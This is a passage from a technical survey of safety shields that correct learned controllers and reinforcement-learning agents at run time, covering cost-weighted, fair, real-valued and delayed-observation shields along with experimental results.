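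The tool first computes every safe move, then finds the strategy with the lowest worst-case cost that uses only those moves. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on two agents that share a charging station on a grid, and on three simulated drones in a warehouse with two rows of shelves. The drones had to keep a minimum distance, and at most one could enter the shelves or use the charging station at a time. The shield could choose among 17 precomputed trajectories for each drone.

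| Case | Longest run of errors b | Game states | Seconds for safe moves | Seconds for lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents on a grid | 2 | 887 | 245 | 67 |
| Two agents on a grid | 5 | 3,456 | 245 | 830 |
| Three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 3,545 | 3,019 |
| Three drones | 5 | 750,000 | 3,545 | 9,822 |

The largest case took about 3.7 hours in total. Raising b from 2 to 5 multiplied the number of states by 4 on the grid and by 18 in the warehouse, so tolerating longer runs of errors takes much more computation as the system grows.

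In both cases, changing one chosen agent's commands had a higher assigned cost than changing the others'. In a published run on the grid, the shield first stops the lower-cost agent from colliding with the higher-cost one at the charging station. One step later, it has to interfere with both, moving the higher-cost agent out of the station and making the other wait, because no agent may enter immediately after another leaves. A higher cost therefore protects an agent only when the rules let the shield choose which agent to correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not measure how often the shield corrected each drone or compare it with a shield that ignores costs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

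Protecting one agent can mean that another never gets to charge, so they define a *fair* shield. A minimal correcting set is a set of agents whose outputs the shield can change to repair an error, with no smaller subset being enough. At the charging station, each drone is such a set on its own. If errors that the shield could repair with or without changing a given agent's output occur infinitely often, a fair shield must leave that agent's output unchanged in infinitely many of them. This requirement leads to a Streett game, like the one Könighofer and colleagues used in 2017 to preserve liveness. It doesn't require equal treatment, so a shield that corrects one drone a thousand times for every time it corrects the other is still fair. The method builds fair shields and minimum-cost shields separately, and the experiments cover only the minimum-cost ones.

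### Interference against performance

All the shields so far intervene only when the controller would break a safety rule. But many problems with a controller, such as long queues at a junction, are a matter of degree, and no single step is clearly wrong. *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) builds shields for this situation. Such a shield may overrule the controller at any time, but it incurs a penalty when it does.

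Two scores measure the result. The behavioural score charges for poor behaviour, for instance the difference between the number of cars waiting in the north–south and east–west directions. The interference score charges for changed commands. Both are long-run averages per step. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, the shield minimizes

λ · interference + (1 − λ) · behaviour

in expectation, against the controller that makes this sum as large as possible.

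Suppose constant correction would reduce the average imbalance at a junction from three cars to two, and each changed command costs 1. Correcting costs λ + 2(1 − λ) per step and doing nothing costs 3(1 − λ), so correction is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.5. Avni and colleagues recommend a high λ for a good controller and a low λ for a poor one.

The interference score can also depend on the past, so it can penalize long recoveries. One example adds a penalty of 1 for the first changed command and 2 for each further one in a row, which acts as a soft counterpart to the limit k. Another example sets a hard limit by forbidding changes to two commands in a row.

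To find the best shield, they model the junction by the number of cars in each of its four queues, up to a maximum. The shield and the controller then play a stochastic game. At each step, the controller proposes a command, the shield keeps or changes it, and new cars arrive at random. An optimal shield in this game needs no memory of past states beyond what the two scores track, so it fits in a lookup table. The table in the experiments had 2,592 entries and took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the controller.

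Avni and colleagues trained a neural network controller to set the traffic lights in a small simulated city. They placed a copy of the shield at each junction and measured the total waiting time of all cars. For most values of λ, the shield intervened less than 10% of the time. With a very low λ, it intervened more often and waiting times rose, because the simple shield made worse decisions than the network. At about λ = 0.5 and above, it never intervened. At λ = 0.4, it reduced waiting times even in traffic like that used for training. The reduction was larger in rush-hour traffic, which the network had not been trained for, once the shield gave more weight to the busier direction.

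In another test, a poorly trained controller got stuck halfway through the simulation and left the main road on red, so traffic in the city froze. The shield kept traffic moving by changing only 20 commands. A shield that deviates only when it must could not have done this, since it cannot enforce liveness.

In exchange, this framework gives up both guarantees of the original shields. A shield can overrule a controller that has broken no rule. It can also let a rule be broken, because a long-run average ignores any finite number of violations. If the rule says that an emergency vehicle must always get a green light, a shield that fails the first ten vehicles and no others still gets a perfect score. The framework's own guarantee applies only to the simplified model of the junction, and Avni and colleagues point out that a good score there implies nothing certain about real traffic. For critical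 rules, an engineer would need a separate safety shield or a game that includes those rules as hard conditions.

*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) describes a game of the second type. A learned controller, the "wizard", sets the standard for performance, and a simpler model of its decisions suggests an action at each step. The player must satisfy a specification on every play and, within that constraint, maximize the rewards it earns for following the suggestions. This produces a new controller that relies on a model of the wizard, whereas a shield must work with any design.

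### Paying for fair decisions

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division to decisions about people. The shield guards a classifier that accepts or rejects applicants one at a time. The hard requirement is that a measure of bias between two groups, such as the difference in their acceptance rates, is below a threshold after a fixed number of decisions T. The soft requirement is to minimize the expected cost of the decisions the shield changes. This cost can vary between decisions. For example, it can be high if the classifier was confident and low if the applicant was borderline.

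The algorithm works backwards from the end. After T decisions, the remaining cost v is 0 if the bias is acceptable and infinite if not. Before that, for a history τ,

v(τ) = Σ θ(x) · min { v(τ, keep), c + v(τ, change) },

where the sum covers every possible next case x, θ(x) is its probability, and c is the cost of changing the classifier's decision. The infinite cost keeps the shield away from any history that could make fairness impossible. A direct computation would have to consider every history, whose number grows exponentially with T. But the bias depends only on a few counts, such as how many people from each group have applied and been accepted. With p such counts, the time grows only in proportion to T^p.

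A simpler rule than the paper's shows how this shield differs from earlier ones. A platform shows four advertisements, each for company A or B with equal probability, and they must not all be for the same company. Changing a decision costs 1 or 5, with equal probability. Suppose the first two advertisements were for A, and the third decision is also A and would cost 1 to change.

If the shield keeps the third decision, the fourth has an even chance of also being A. The shield would then have to change the fourth at an average cost of 3, so the expected cost of waiting is 1.5. Changing the third decision costs 1 and removes the risk, so the shield intervenes even though the design could still have satisfied the rule by itself. A classical shield would wait. After the first two decisions for A, its expected cost is 0.75, compared with 0.625 for the optimal shield. If every change cost the same,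 the optimal shield would wait too. When some corrections cost less than others, minimizing cost can therefore require deviating before it is necessary.

The probabilities θ affect only the intervention cost. If they are wrong, this cost may be higher than necessary, but the outcome is still fair in every run. In experiments with several classifiers, the shielded decisions always met the threshold over a fixed horizon, usually with a small loss of accuracy or other utility. The loss grew as the threshold became stricter. If fairness must hold at the end of every period, such as each quarter, the guarantee also requires that enough members of each group appear in each period. When this condition failed, some runs ended unfairly.

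In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) object that such shields switch abruptly between no control and full control. They also point out that these shields guarantee nothing about the long-run limit. Their *energy shield* intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as past decisions become less fair.

In the main example, two companies bid equally for advertising space, so each should receive about half of it. If μ is company A's share so far, one possible energy function is ζ(μ) = 1 − e^(−20(μ − 0.5)²). When A is ahead and the next decision favours A, the shield changes that decision with probability ζ(μ). That probability is 5% when A's share is 55%, 18% at 60% and 83% at 80%. The shield never changes a decision that favours the company that is behind.

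If the platform chooses A 70% of the time, the share settles where the platform's pull towards 70% balances the shield's push back. This is the solution of μ = 0.7 · (1 − ζ(μ)), about 59%. The shield cannot bring the share to 50% because its force is zero there. To reach 50%, an engineer would have to centre the function on a lower value.

Each changed decision moves one advertisement from A to B, so lowering A's share from 70% to 59% requires changing about 11% of all decisions, and no shield can reach 59% with fewer. A deterministic shield that acts only when the share is about to exceed 60% changes about 10%, so random intervention doesn't reduce the total here. It does spread the corrections over time and control the limit that A's share approaches. Cano and colleagues use both properties to find the least intrusive energy shield for a given target.

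An energy shield keeps the share within the tolerated range only with high probability, for instance 99%, and only after an initial period in which the share fluctuates widely. The 2024 shields, by contrast, guarantee a fair result at the end of a fixed horizon in every run. An employer whose regulator checks each year's hiring would need that guarantee, but an advertising platform might accept a small risk of temporary imbalance in return for smoother corrections.

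## From 2019: small corrections to real-valued outputs

A shield for a traffic light chooses among a few outputs, so the number of changed signals is a good measure of a correction's size. A steering angle or an insulin dose, however, can take infinitely many values. To apply the earlier methods to such values, an engineer has to replace each numerical condition in the rules with a Boolean variable. Wu and colleagues did this in 2017, replacing x + y > 3.53 with P₁. This step, called predicate abstraction, discards information that a shield needs.

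Suppose a rule requires a dose above 2 units and the controller gives 1. Doses of 2.1 and 20 units both satisfy the rule, and both flip the same variable. A shield that counts changed variables therefore ranks them equally.

A Boolean correction may also choose truth values that no number can satisfy. For example, suppose an engine controller outputs µ, the relative error in the air-fuel mixture. Let B₁ stand for |µ| < 0.2 and B₂ for |µ| < 0.02. If µ is −0.25, both are false. If the rule requires B₂, the smallest Boolean correction sets B₂ to true and leaves B₁ false, but no number has an absolute value that is both at least 0.2 and below 0.02.

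### Removing impossible combinations

In 2019, Wu, Wang and colleagues addressed both problems in *Shield Synthesis for Real*. They decided against testing each Boolean correction with a solver and trying another if it has no solution, because a shield must respond within the same time step and the number of attempts needed is generally unpredictable.

Their tool removes the impossible combinations before the system runs. It solves the burst-error game from 2016, then adds two automata and solves the game again:

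- The feasibility automaton reads the shield's outputs. The shield loses if it chooses a combination that no real numbers satisfy.
- The relaxation automaton reads the inputs and the design's outputs. If these are impossible, for example because B₂ is true and B₁ false or because time has run backwards, the shield wins automatically. It therefore doesn't have to prepare for them.

The tool finds contradictions using linear programming, which either finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities or shows that none exist. If a condition also involves the inputs, the tool checks that every possible input has at least one valid output.

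The tool solves the first game without the relaxation automaton, so it discards positions that only an impossible input could make dangerous. It may therefore miss a shield that exists.

Users can also add their own assumptions about the design to the relaxation automaton. The automaton's "impossible" state has no exit, so if an assumption fails once, the shield may break any rule from then on. The 2015 method had the same weakness when an engineer wrongly listed a rule as already proven.

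### One correction from start to finish

Suppose |µ| must stay below 0.2 while the engine is in power mode, and below 0.02 after it switches to normal mode. The last three values in power mode were 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. The engine then switches to normal mode and the controller outputs −0.25.

1. The shield converts −0.25 into truth values. Both B₁ and B₂ are false.
2. The Boolean shield must make B₂ true. The game has ruled out changing B₂ alone, so it sets both variables to true.
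3. The shield predicts the next value from recent ones. A straight line through 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09 gives 0.06, which is too high.
4. Because the prediction failed, a solver looks for the permitted value v that minimizes |v − m|, where m is the average of the last N outputs. With N = 3, m is 0.12, so the solver moves as close to 0.02 as it can. No number below 0.02 is the largest, so it needs a small margin. With a margin of 0.001, the shield outputs 0.019.

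The permitted value closest to the controller's own output would have been −0.019. Wu and colleagues instead minimize the distance to recent outputs because they want a smooth signal. This makes sense if the wrong value is a glitch, but less sense if a sudden change was needed, such as a swerve around an obstacle, and the controller merely went too far.

If the prediction in the third step had been valid, the shield would have used it without minimizing anything. When the Boolean shield changes no variable, the shield outputs the original numbers. But the algorithm as printed recomputes every output if even one variable changes, so correcting a water tank's inflow could also alter a harmless outflow.

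### Synthesis times and delays

Wu and colleagues built shields for 13 specifications from seven applications. The table shows one specification from each application. The last two columns give the response times when the prediction was valid and when the shield needed the solver.

| Application | States in specification | States in shield | Synthesis (seconds) | Prediction (µs) | Solver (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
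| Engine, five rules | 23 | 158 | 1.15 | 245 | 280 |
| Driving through a junction | 14 | 164 | 0.8 | 318 | 202 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 48 | 0.55 | 292 | 290 |
| General control | 19 | 118 | 0.52 | 299 | 395 |
| Drone | 5 | 7 | 0.08 | 299 | 314 |
| Blood glucose | 5 | 6 | 0.1 | 225 | 313 |
| Water tank | 6 | 10 | 0.1 | 295 | 222 |

No shield took longer than 1.15 seconds to build. When the design obeyed the rules, the shield responded in less than a microsecond, and a correction took less than half a millisecond. The prediction step, meant to save time, saved less than 10% on average and was slower than the solver for four of the 13 specifications.

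The glucose rule sets a minimum dose but no maximum. The shield's preference for values near recent ones may keep a corrected dose reasonable but does not guarantee it, so an engineer would have to add an upper limit to the rules.

In a driving simulation, a car had to stop at a junction to let another car pass. The researchers made the first car accelerate unexpectedly one second after it should have stopped, and the shield prevented a collision. In an engine simulation, the shield kept µ within its limits throughout. But µ only describes the mixture, so correcting µ does not change the mixture itself. Wu and colleagues explain that the aim is to protect other components that use the signal, but those components then act on a value that differs from the engine's actual one.

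Like the burst-error game it builds on, the 2019 method sets no time limit on deviation. It also sets no maximum size for a correction. It keeps the solver's value as close to recent outputs as the rules allow, but the value can still be far from them.

### Integers, arrays and other data

The 2019 tool handles only linear conditions on real numbers. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extended shields to many other kinds of data, including integers and arrays, and to non-linear arithmetic. LTL, or linear temporal logic, expresses rules about what must hold at the next step, always or eventually. In this version, the conditions in these rules can come from any mathematical theory for which an algorithm can decide a certain class of formulas.

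In the main example, the input x and the output y are integers. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must be at most x. Suppose x was 5 at the last step and is now 10, and the design outputs 11. The first condition requires y to be above 9 and the second requires it to be at most 10, so the shield must output 10.

The method groups inputs by the Boolean responses they allow, then solves a Boolean game. An engineer can keep the whole winning region, which lets the shield accept every safe output, or only one winning controller, which is faster to compute. A shield built from a single controller breaks the guarantee of no unnecessary deviation, because it overrides any output whose truth values differ from that controller's choice, even if the output is safe.

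Grouping inputs more simply can have the same effect. In the example, an input of 0 permits y = 2 if the previous input was 10 or more. A simplified version treats 0 like 9, the input below 10 that leaves the fewest options. When x = 9, no integer is both above x and at most 9, so this version has no entry for outputs in that range. It therefore replaces the harmless 2 with a value such as −1.

Rodríguez and colleagues find the closest safe output by giving the solver a hard constraint that the output is safe and a soft constraint that no other safe output is closer to the design's output. If the safe values are 6 to 9 and the design outputs 4, the shield outputs 6. They prove that a closest value always exists for integers and state that the same holds for other decidable theories. But the engine example shows that there is no closest value for real numbers with a strict limit such as |µ|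 < 0.02.

On the 13 specifications from 2019, the new method took 157 µs on average to compute any safe output and 171 µs, about 9% longer, to compute the closest one. The paper gives 557 µs for the 2019 method, but this figure adds prediction time to solver time, which Wu and colleagues report as two separate cases. Those cases take 266 and 294 µs, so the new method is less than twice as fast. The new method minimizes the size of each correction but, like the 2019 method, does not limit how long deviation lasts.

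### The closest safe action for a robot

A robot's learned controller usually outputs several numbers at once, such as a speed and a turning rate. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a shield for a robot that navigates unknown surroundings with distance sensors. Before the robot runs, an algorithm checks that the safety rules leave a safe action in every situation. For one version of the rules, the check found situations with no safe action, although none had occurred in 500 test runs.

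When the controller proposes an unsafe action, an optimizer looks for the safe action whose turning rate is closest to the proposed one. If the optimizer runs out of time, the shield uses any safe action. The comparison below covers a well-trained controller and the same controller without its distance sensors. The loop rule forbids repeating an action in nearly the same position within a certain number of steps.

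| Shield | Trained: success | Trained: collisions | No sensors: success | No sensors: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| collision rules | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| collision and loop rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
| the same, with closest action | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles between the sensors' beams. Choosing the closest action helped much more when the controller was poor, presumably because the shield then had to intervene more often. They list the time needed to compute a safe action as an open problem.

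Many other methods measure closeness across all the numbers in an action. If the controller proposes a vector a, they return the safe vector a′ that minimizes ‖a − a′‖². *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this boundary projection, because every unsafe action ends up on the edge of the safe set. Each step requires solving one quadratic program, an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Researchers often approximate the safe set by a convex one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) notes that the closest point is then unique.

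The computation needed per step depends on the robot and on the definition of closeness. For the walking robot in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026), the shield only has to move the next foothold to the nearest permitted point on a line. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) covers controllers that output a probability distribution with several distinct options. Its shield solves one nonlinear program per step to search for a safe trajectory with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

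Approximations can take less computation. The shield in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) samples 100 or 200 actions and, of those predicted to be safe, picks the one closest to the original. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to produce a nearby safe action directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a formula to correct a four-legged robot's commands. All three use a learned model to predict which actions are safe, so an action can be close to the original and still be unsafe.

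*Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) argues that choosing the closest safe action by plain distance ignores how a correction affects later performance, so it weights changes differently in each state. Other shields replace an unsafe command without looking for a close alternative. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a train's shield can respond to any unsafe command by braking as hard as possible. The shield in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) switches to a verified backup controller, which needs no optimization while the system runs.

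### Small corrections can last longer

None of these definitions of closeness limits how long a shield may deviate. The smallest correction can even prolong deviation, as at the traffic crossing, and the effect can be much larger with numerical outputs. Suppose a car is at position 0 on a road and can move sideways by at most 1 per step. From step 1 on, an obstacle blocks every position between −1 and 1. The controller makes one error and then passes the obstacle on the left.

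| Step | Controller | Shield with closest correction | Shield with larger correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 (error) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 3 and later | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

The first shield makes the closest correction, which changes the position by 0.9, and the second makes a larger one of 1.1. But the first shield's correction puts the position on the wrong side of the obstacle, with no way to cross. The first shield then has to change the position by 2.5 at every step until the obstacle ends, while the second makes no further corrections.

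Kim and colleagues observed a related problem when their shield used only the collision rules. It often kept a bad controller from crashing, but the robot moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rule makes this repetition less likely but does not limit the number of corrections in a row.

Smoothness is a separate goal too. The shield in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) favors safe commands near the previous one but, like the 2019 method, does not require them. Cano and colleagues make smoothness a strict requirement by adding limits on speed and acceleration to the safety game. To enforce a limit on the k-th derivative of position, the shield must store k past positions, and they prove that less memory is not enough. Here k is the order of the derivative and is unrelated to recovery time.

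*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, lists rules for returning control as a separate requirement when a system switches to a backup controller. The 2015 counter could supply such a rule for numerical outputs. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the original numbers pass through whenever the Boolean shield changes nothing. If every condition concerns only current values, limiting Boolean deviations to k steps would therefore also limit changes to the numbers to those steps, and the solver could still choose a nearby value at each one.

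## To 2026: what recovery guarantees mean for learning agents

The k-step limit suits a finished controller that rarely makes mistakes, but many newer shields guard agents that are still learning and often make mistakes. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. By trial and error, it learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns as much reward as possible.

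*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses shields to enforce a safety specification both while the agent learns and afterwards. This shield needs more information than a traffic-light shield, because a rule such as "never hit a wall" depends on how the environment responds, whereas the traffic rules restrict only the lights. The engineer therefore also supplies an abstraction of the environment, a finite automaton that can be coarse but must include everything the environment might do. The synthesis algorithm combines this abstraction with the safety automaton into a safety game and computes the winning region as before.

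One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The agent's task is to save energy. Nobody has modelled how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, and the shield does not need such a model.

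### Minimum interference for a learner

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield minimally interfering if it blocks an action only when it has to. They prove that for every action their shield blocks, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far in which that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

The result depends on the abstraction. If the engineer knew only that the inflow was at most 3 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 90 litres. It would still count as minimally interfering, even though opening the valve at 92 litres would be harmless in the real tank.

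Unlike the 2017 definition of a shield, this one still constrains the shield after the first wrong output. The shield updates its state with the executed action, so it evaluates each new proposal from the situation its corrections have led to. This condition rules out a shield that takes over permanently after one mistake. It closely resembles the transparency of Pinisetty and colleagues and has the same limitation of not looking ahead. If an action is unsafe, the basic construction substitutes a safe action that is "arbitrary but fixed".

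Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions so that the shield can choose better substitutes. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and picks one itself only if every listed action is unsafe. If a robot ranks north first, east second and south third, and there is a wall to the north, the shield sends it east. Many learning algorithms already estimate the value of every action, so they can produce the ranking with little extra computation. The ranking gives the shield information about the task that the safety rules do not contain. Methods for real-valued outputs usually pick the numerically closest safe action instead, which may be a poor choice for the task.

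After the correction, the agent updates its estimate for east with the reward it received. It can treat north in one of two ways:

- It can assign north a punishment. It then learns that north is a bad choice here without ever hitting the wall.
- It can assign north the same reward as east. North then becomes another name for east in this state, and the agent has no reason to stop proposing it.

The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases, because punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions and shared rewards do not discourage them.

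Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, but only if the shield chooses substitute actions with probabilities that don't change over time. These probabilities may depend on the state and the ranking. Under this condition, the shield is effectively part of the agent's environment. A shield that improves while the agent trains doesn't meet the condition. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes by default, so the convergence argument applies only between updates or once the shield stops changing.

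### An early test of ranked actions

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the list on a robot in a 15-by-9 grid. The robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another robot that circled the centre. They varied the length of the list and whether rejected actions were punished.

Only the robot with a list of three actions and no punishment found the optimal path. Robots with a single action or with punishments settled on a worse one. The shielded robots all stayed safe, so they differed only in what they learned.

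The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from gentler corrections, because the robot with a list of three actions also learned more from each step. After a correction, it could update up to four estimates at once, while the robot with a single action updated two. Alshiekh and colleagues plot the rewards but do not report how often the shield intervened. The 2017 result comes from a small grid and an agent that stored its estimates in a table, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect for large neural networks.

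Interference did not always slow learning. In a driving simulation and in the water tank, shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones. In the video game Seaquest, where the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, performance did not change.

### An agent that sees the true state

The 2016 drone planner fell behind because it received no information about the correction. An agent that observes the true state at each step chooses its next action based on its state after the correction.

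This removes the main difficulty of the 2015 construction. When the agent and the shield see the same state, the violation monitor's tracked set always has exactly one member, so the subset construction is unnecessary and the game needs only one state for each pair of specification and abstraction states. The shield deviates only at steps where the agent proposes an unsafe action, so it is 1-stabilizing in Bloem and colleagues' terms, whatever the rule.

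That includes the rule with two permanent branches, for which no k-stabilizing shield exists. The shield still deviates for just as long, but a different set of outputs now counts as errors. The 2015 monitor accepts outputs from the branch that the shield did not take, but when the agent can see the correction, each of those outputs is a new error.

k-stabilization therefore adds almost nothing for such an agent. The bound k = 1 holds automatically, and it does not limit how many steps in a row the shield deviates, because the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions. A run of deviations ends when the agent reaches a state where its preferred action is safe or learns to prefer a safe one. A preemptive shield, which offers only safe actions, avoids such runs.

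The argument depends on what "the true state" includes. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that a learning agent observes the states of both the shield and the environment. They drop this assumption for an agent that has finished training, and present it as an advantage that such an agent need not know about the shield at all. But if a rule depends on the past, the agent can then lack information about the true state even though it observes its environment perfectly.

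Suppose a trained policy for the water tank takes only the water level as input and outputs "closed" for the valve at every step. The valve has been closed for some time, and the level rises by 2 litres per step once it opens.

| Step | Water level | Policy | Shield | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | closed | open | the tank could run dry |
| 1 | 3 | closed | open | the tank could run dry, and the valve has just opened |
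| 2 | 5 | closed | open | the valve must stay open for one more step |
| 3 | 7 | closed | closed | legal |

At step 2, the level alone would permit closing the valve, but the rule still forbids it because of the valve's history, which the policy does not observe. This rule limits the delay to three steps, but a rule with a permanent consequence could make the deviation endless.

If a rule concerns only the current state and the agent can observe everything the abstraction distinguishes, the shield's state adds no information and resynchronization is immediate. Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, lists the need to sense the system's state perfectly among the difficulties of using shields in practice.

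### Agents that fall out of step again

Some agents, such as policies built on recurrent neural networks, carry information from step to step. If that information includes the actions the agent proposed, a correction by the shield makes it false, and the agent may act on it long after the environment has changed. An engineer can prevent this by feeding the executed action back to the agent. A black-box policy that doesn't accept this input has the same problem as the drone planner.

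Delayed observations cause a temporary version of the problem. With a delay of δ steps, an agent must estimate the current state from an old observation and its own actions since then. If the shield changed one of those actions, the estimate can stay wrong for δ further choices, until the agent observes the effect. This resembles a recovery phase of δ + 1 steps, counting the correction itself. But a choice based on the wrong estimate may also be unsafe, and if the shield corrects it, the delay starts again.

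The shield also has to work with old observations. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields that compute every state the environment could have reached since the last observation and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. This set of possible states plays a similar role to the set in the violation monitor, but the uncertainty is about the environment rather than the design.

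They measured how often such shields intervene. A robot collected treasures in a grid while a child, whom it must not hit, chased it at random. The figures below are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay (steps) | Interventions | Share of steps | Treasures collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 4.5% | 42.5 |
| 1 | 107.5 | 5.4% | 34.3 |
| 2 | 114.1 | 5.7% | 31.5 |
| 3 | 122.0 | 6.1% | 26.8 |

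A delay of three steps increased interventions by a third and reduced the treasures the robot collected by more than a third. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to the shield, which keeps the robot further away because the child's position is less certain. The figures therefore do not isolate the effect of an agent that is out of sync.

In these runs, the shield replaced an unsafe action with the one that leads, on average, furthest from any unsafe state. A second shield chose the action that leads to states that stay safe under the longest delays. It intervened 85.0 times without a delay, 6% less often than the first shield, and 95.9 times with a one-step delay, 11% less often. With a three-step delay, the two shields intervened about equally often. The choice of substitute action therefore affected later interference, as it did at the traffic crossing, but only slightly, because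 both shields made the same correction in most states.

In a driving simulation with the same kind of shield, longer delays also increased the total time the shield spent intervening. The interventions came in several stretches because the shield guarded against the other car's worst possible behaviour, which often did not happen. A limit on consecutive deviations would not capture this pattern.

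Partial observation can keep an agent's estimate of its state wrong for longer than a fixed delay can. For example, a robot in a long corridor of identical-looking cells proposes to move north, but the shield makes it wait, and it sees the same walls as before. If it assumes that it moved, its estimate stays one cell off until it reaches a landmark. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, study agents in such settings. Their shield forces the agent to select only safe actions. The environment then executes exactly what the agent selected, so a correction cannot mislead the agent about its own actions.

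Such shields are hard to compute. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even finding a policy can be undecidable under partial observation. In practice, a shield may have to treat some safe actions as unsafe, which violates minimum interference.

Committed plans are the fourth case. An agent that chooses a route of ten moves and executes it without looking again is in the same position as the drone's planner for those ten moves. A standard form of such plans in reinforcement learning is the option, an action that extends over several steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies shields to options. The problem disappears if the agent replans whenever the executed action differs from the planned one.

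Some shields for robots also commit to a complete failsafe manoeuvre, such as braking to a full stop, when they detect danger. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that this can lead to "significant recovery times" and therefore aims for fewer interventions. Here the agent knows exactly where the robot is, and the delay comes from the time the robot needs to stop and start moving again.

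### How often an exploring agent errs

Fail-safe mode is based on the assumption that errors are rare. That is much less plausible for an agent that learns by trial and error, because the agent has to try actions whose effects it does not know.

A common exploration method picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets ε to 0.05. Suppose half of the random actions are unsafe and the agent makes no other errors. The error rate is then e = 0.025 per step. A shield with k = 2 enters fail-safe mode at the first two errors in a row, which on average takes

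(1 + e) / e² = 1,640 steps.

A training run over thousands of episodes is far longer than that. At the 4.5% rate that Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured without a delay, the average would be about 500 steps, or a quarter of one of their runs. Both figures assume independent errors, but an agent near a hazard is likely to make several close together, which would trigger fail-safe mode sooner.

Fail-safe mode is especially harmful during training. If the shield ignores the agent's proposals from then on, the rewards no longer depend on them, so the agent learns nothing from its own choices. Restarting the shield with each episode would limit the harm, but some tasks have no episodes.

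A shield that resets its counter after each error works much better. It may deviate only if an error occurred in the last k steps. With e = 0.025, 4.9% of steps meet this condition if k = 2, and 11.9% if k = 5. For an agent with memory that sees neither the corrections nor the true state, this design would still usefully limit interference, provided the rule permits a limit. Burst-error shields would also keep responding to the agent, but with no limit on interference.

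Exploration helps an admissible shield, which may need a particular output from the design before it can recover. An ε-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.05 picks each action with a probability of at least 1.25% at every step. If a single helpful action is always enough, and a missed chance does not rule out later ones, recovery takes at most 80 steps on average. A trained agent that no longer explores always picks its preferred action, which may never be the one the shield needs.

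*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same property for liveness. An agent that explores this way eventually tries every action the shield allows, so it can be enough for the shield to keep the goal reachable.

Errors may also stay frequent after training. If rejected actions receive the same reward as their substitutes, the agent has no reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions, and its final policy may propose one every time it visits a certain state. In the grid experiment, the method that found the optimal path assigned rewards this way. An engineer who adopts it for its performance cannot assume that errors will become rare.

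Few papers report how often a shield intervenes while an agent is learning. Like most work in the field, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports rewards and safety violations for its demonstrations, which do not show how often the shield intervened. In the experiments by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the robot followed a programmed strategy and did not learn, so their intervention rates of 4.5% to 6.1% are not an estimate of the rate for an exploring agent.

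### Minimum interference in 2025 and 2026

At the AAMAS conference in May 2026, Anand and colleagues presented a formal treatment of shields that follows the usual criterion for safety. The shield blocks an action if, whatever the agent does afterwards, the probability of a violation within a limited time would remain above zero. They also described shields as intervening "if and only if" the system will surely violate its specification. Read literally, this would be too late for a safety shield, which must act as soon as the environment could force a violation.

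Their shield also enforces liveness, where no single action is ever too late. They therefore define minimum interference in two further ways:

- Every finite history that could still lead to success should be almost as likely with the shield as without it. For any length of history and any tolerance, they prove that suitable settings of the shield achieve this.
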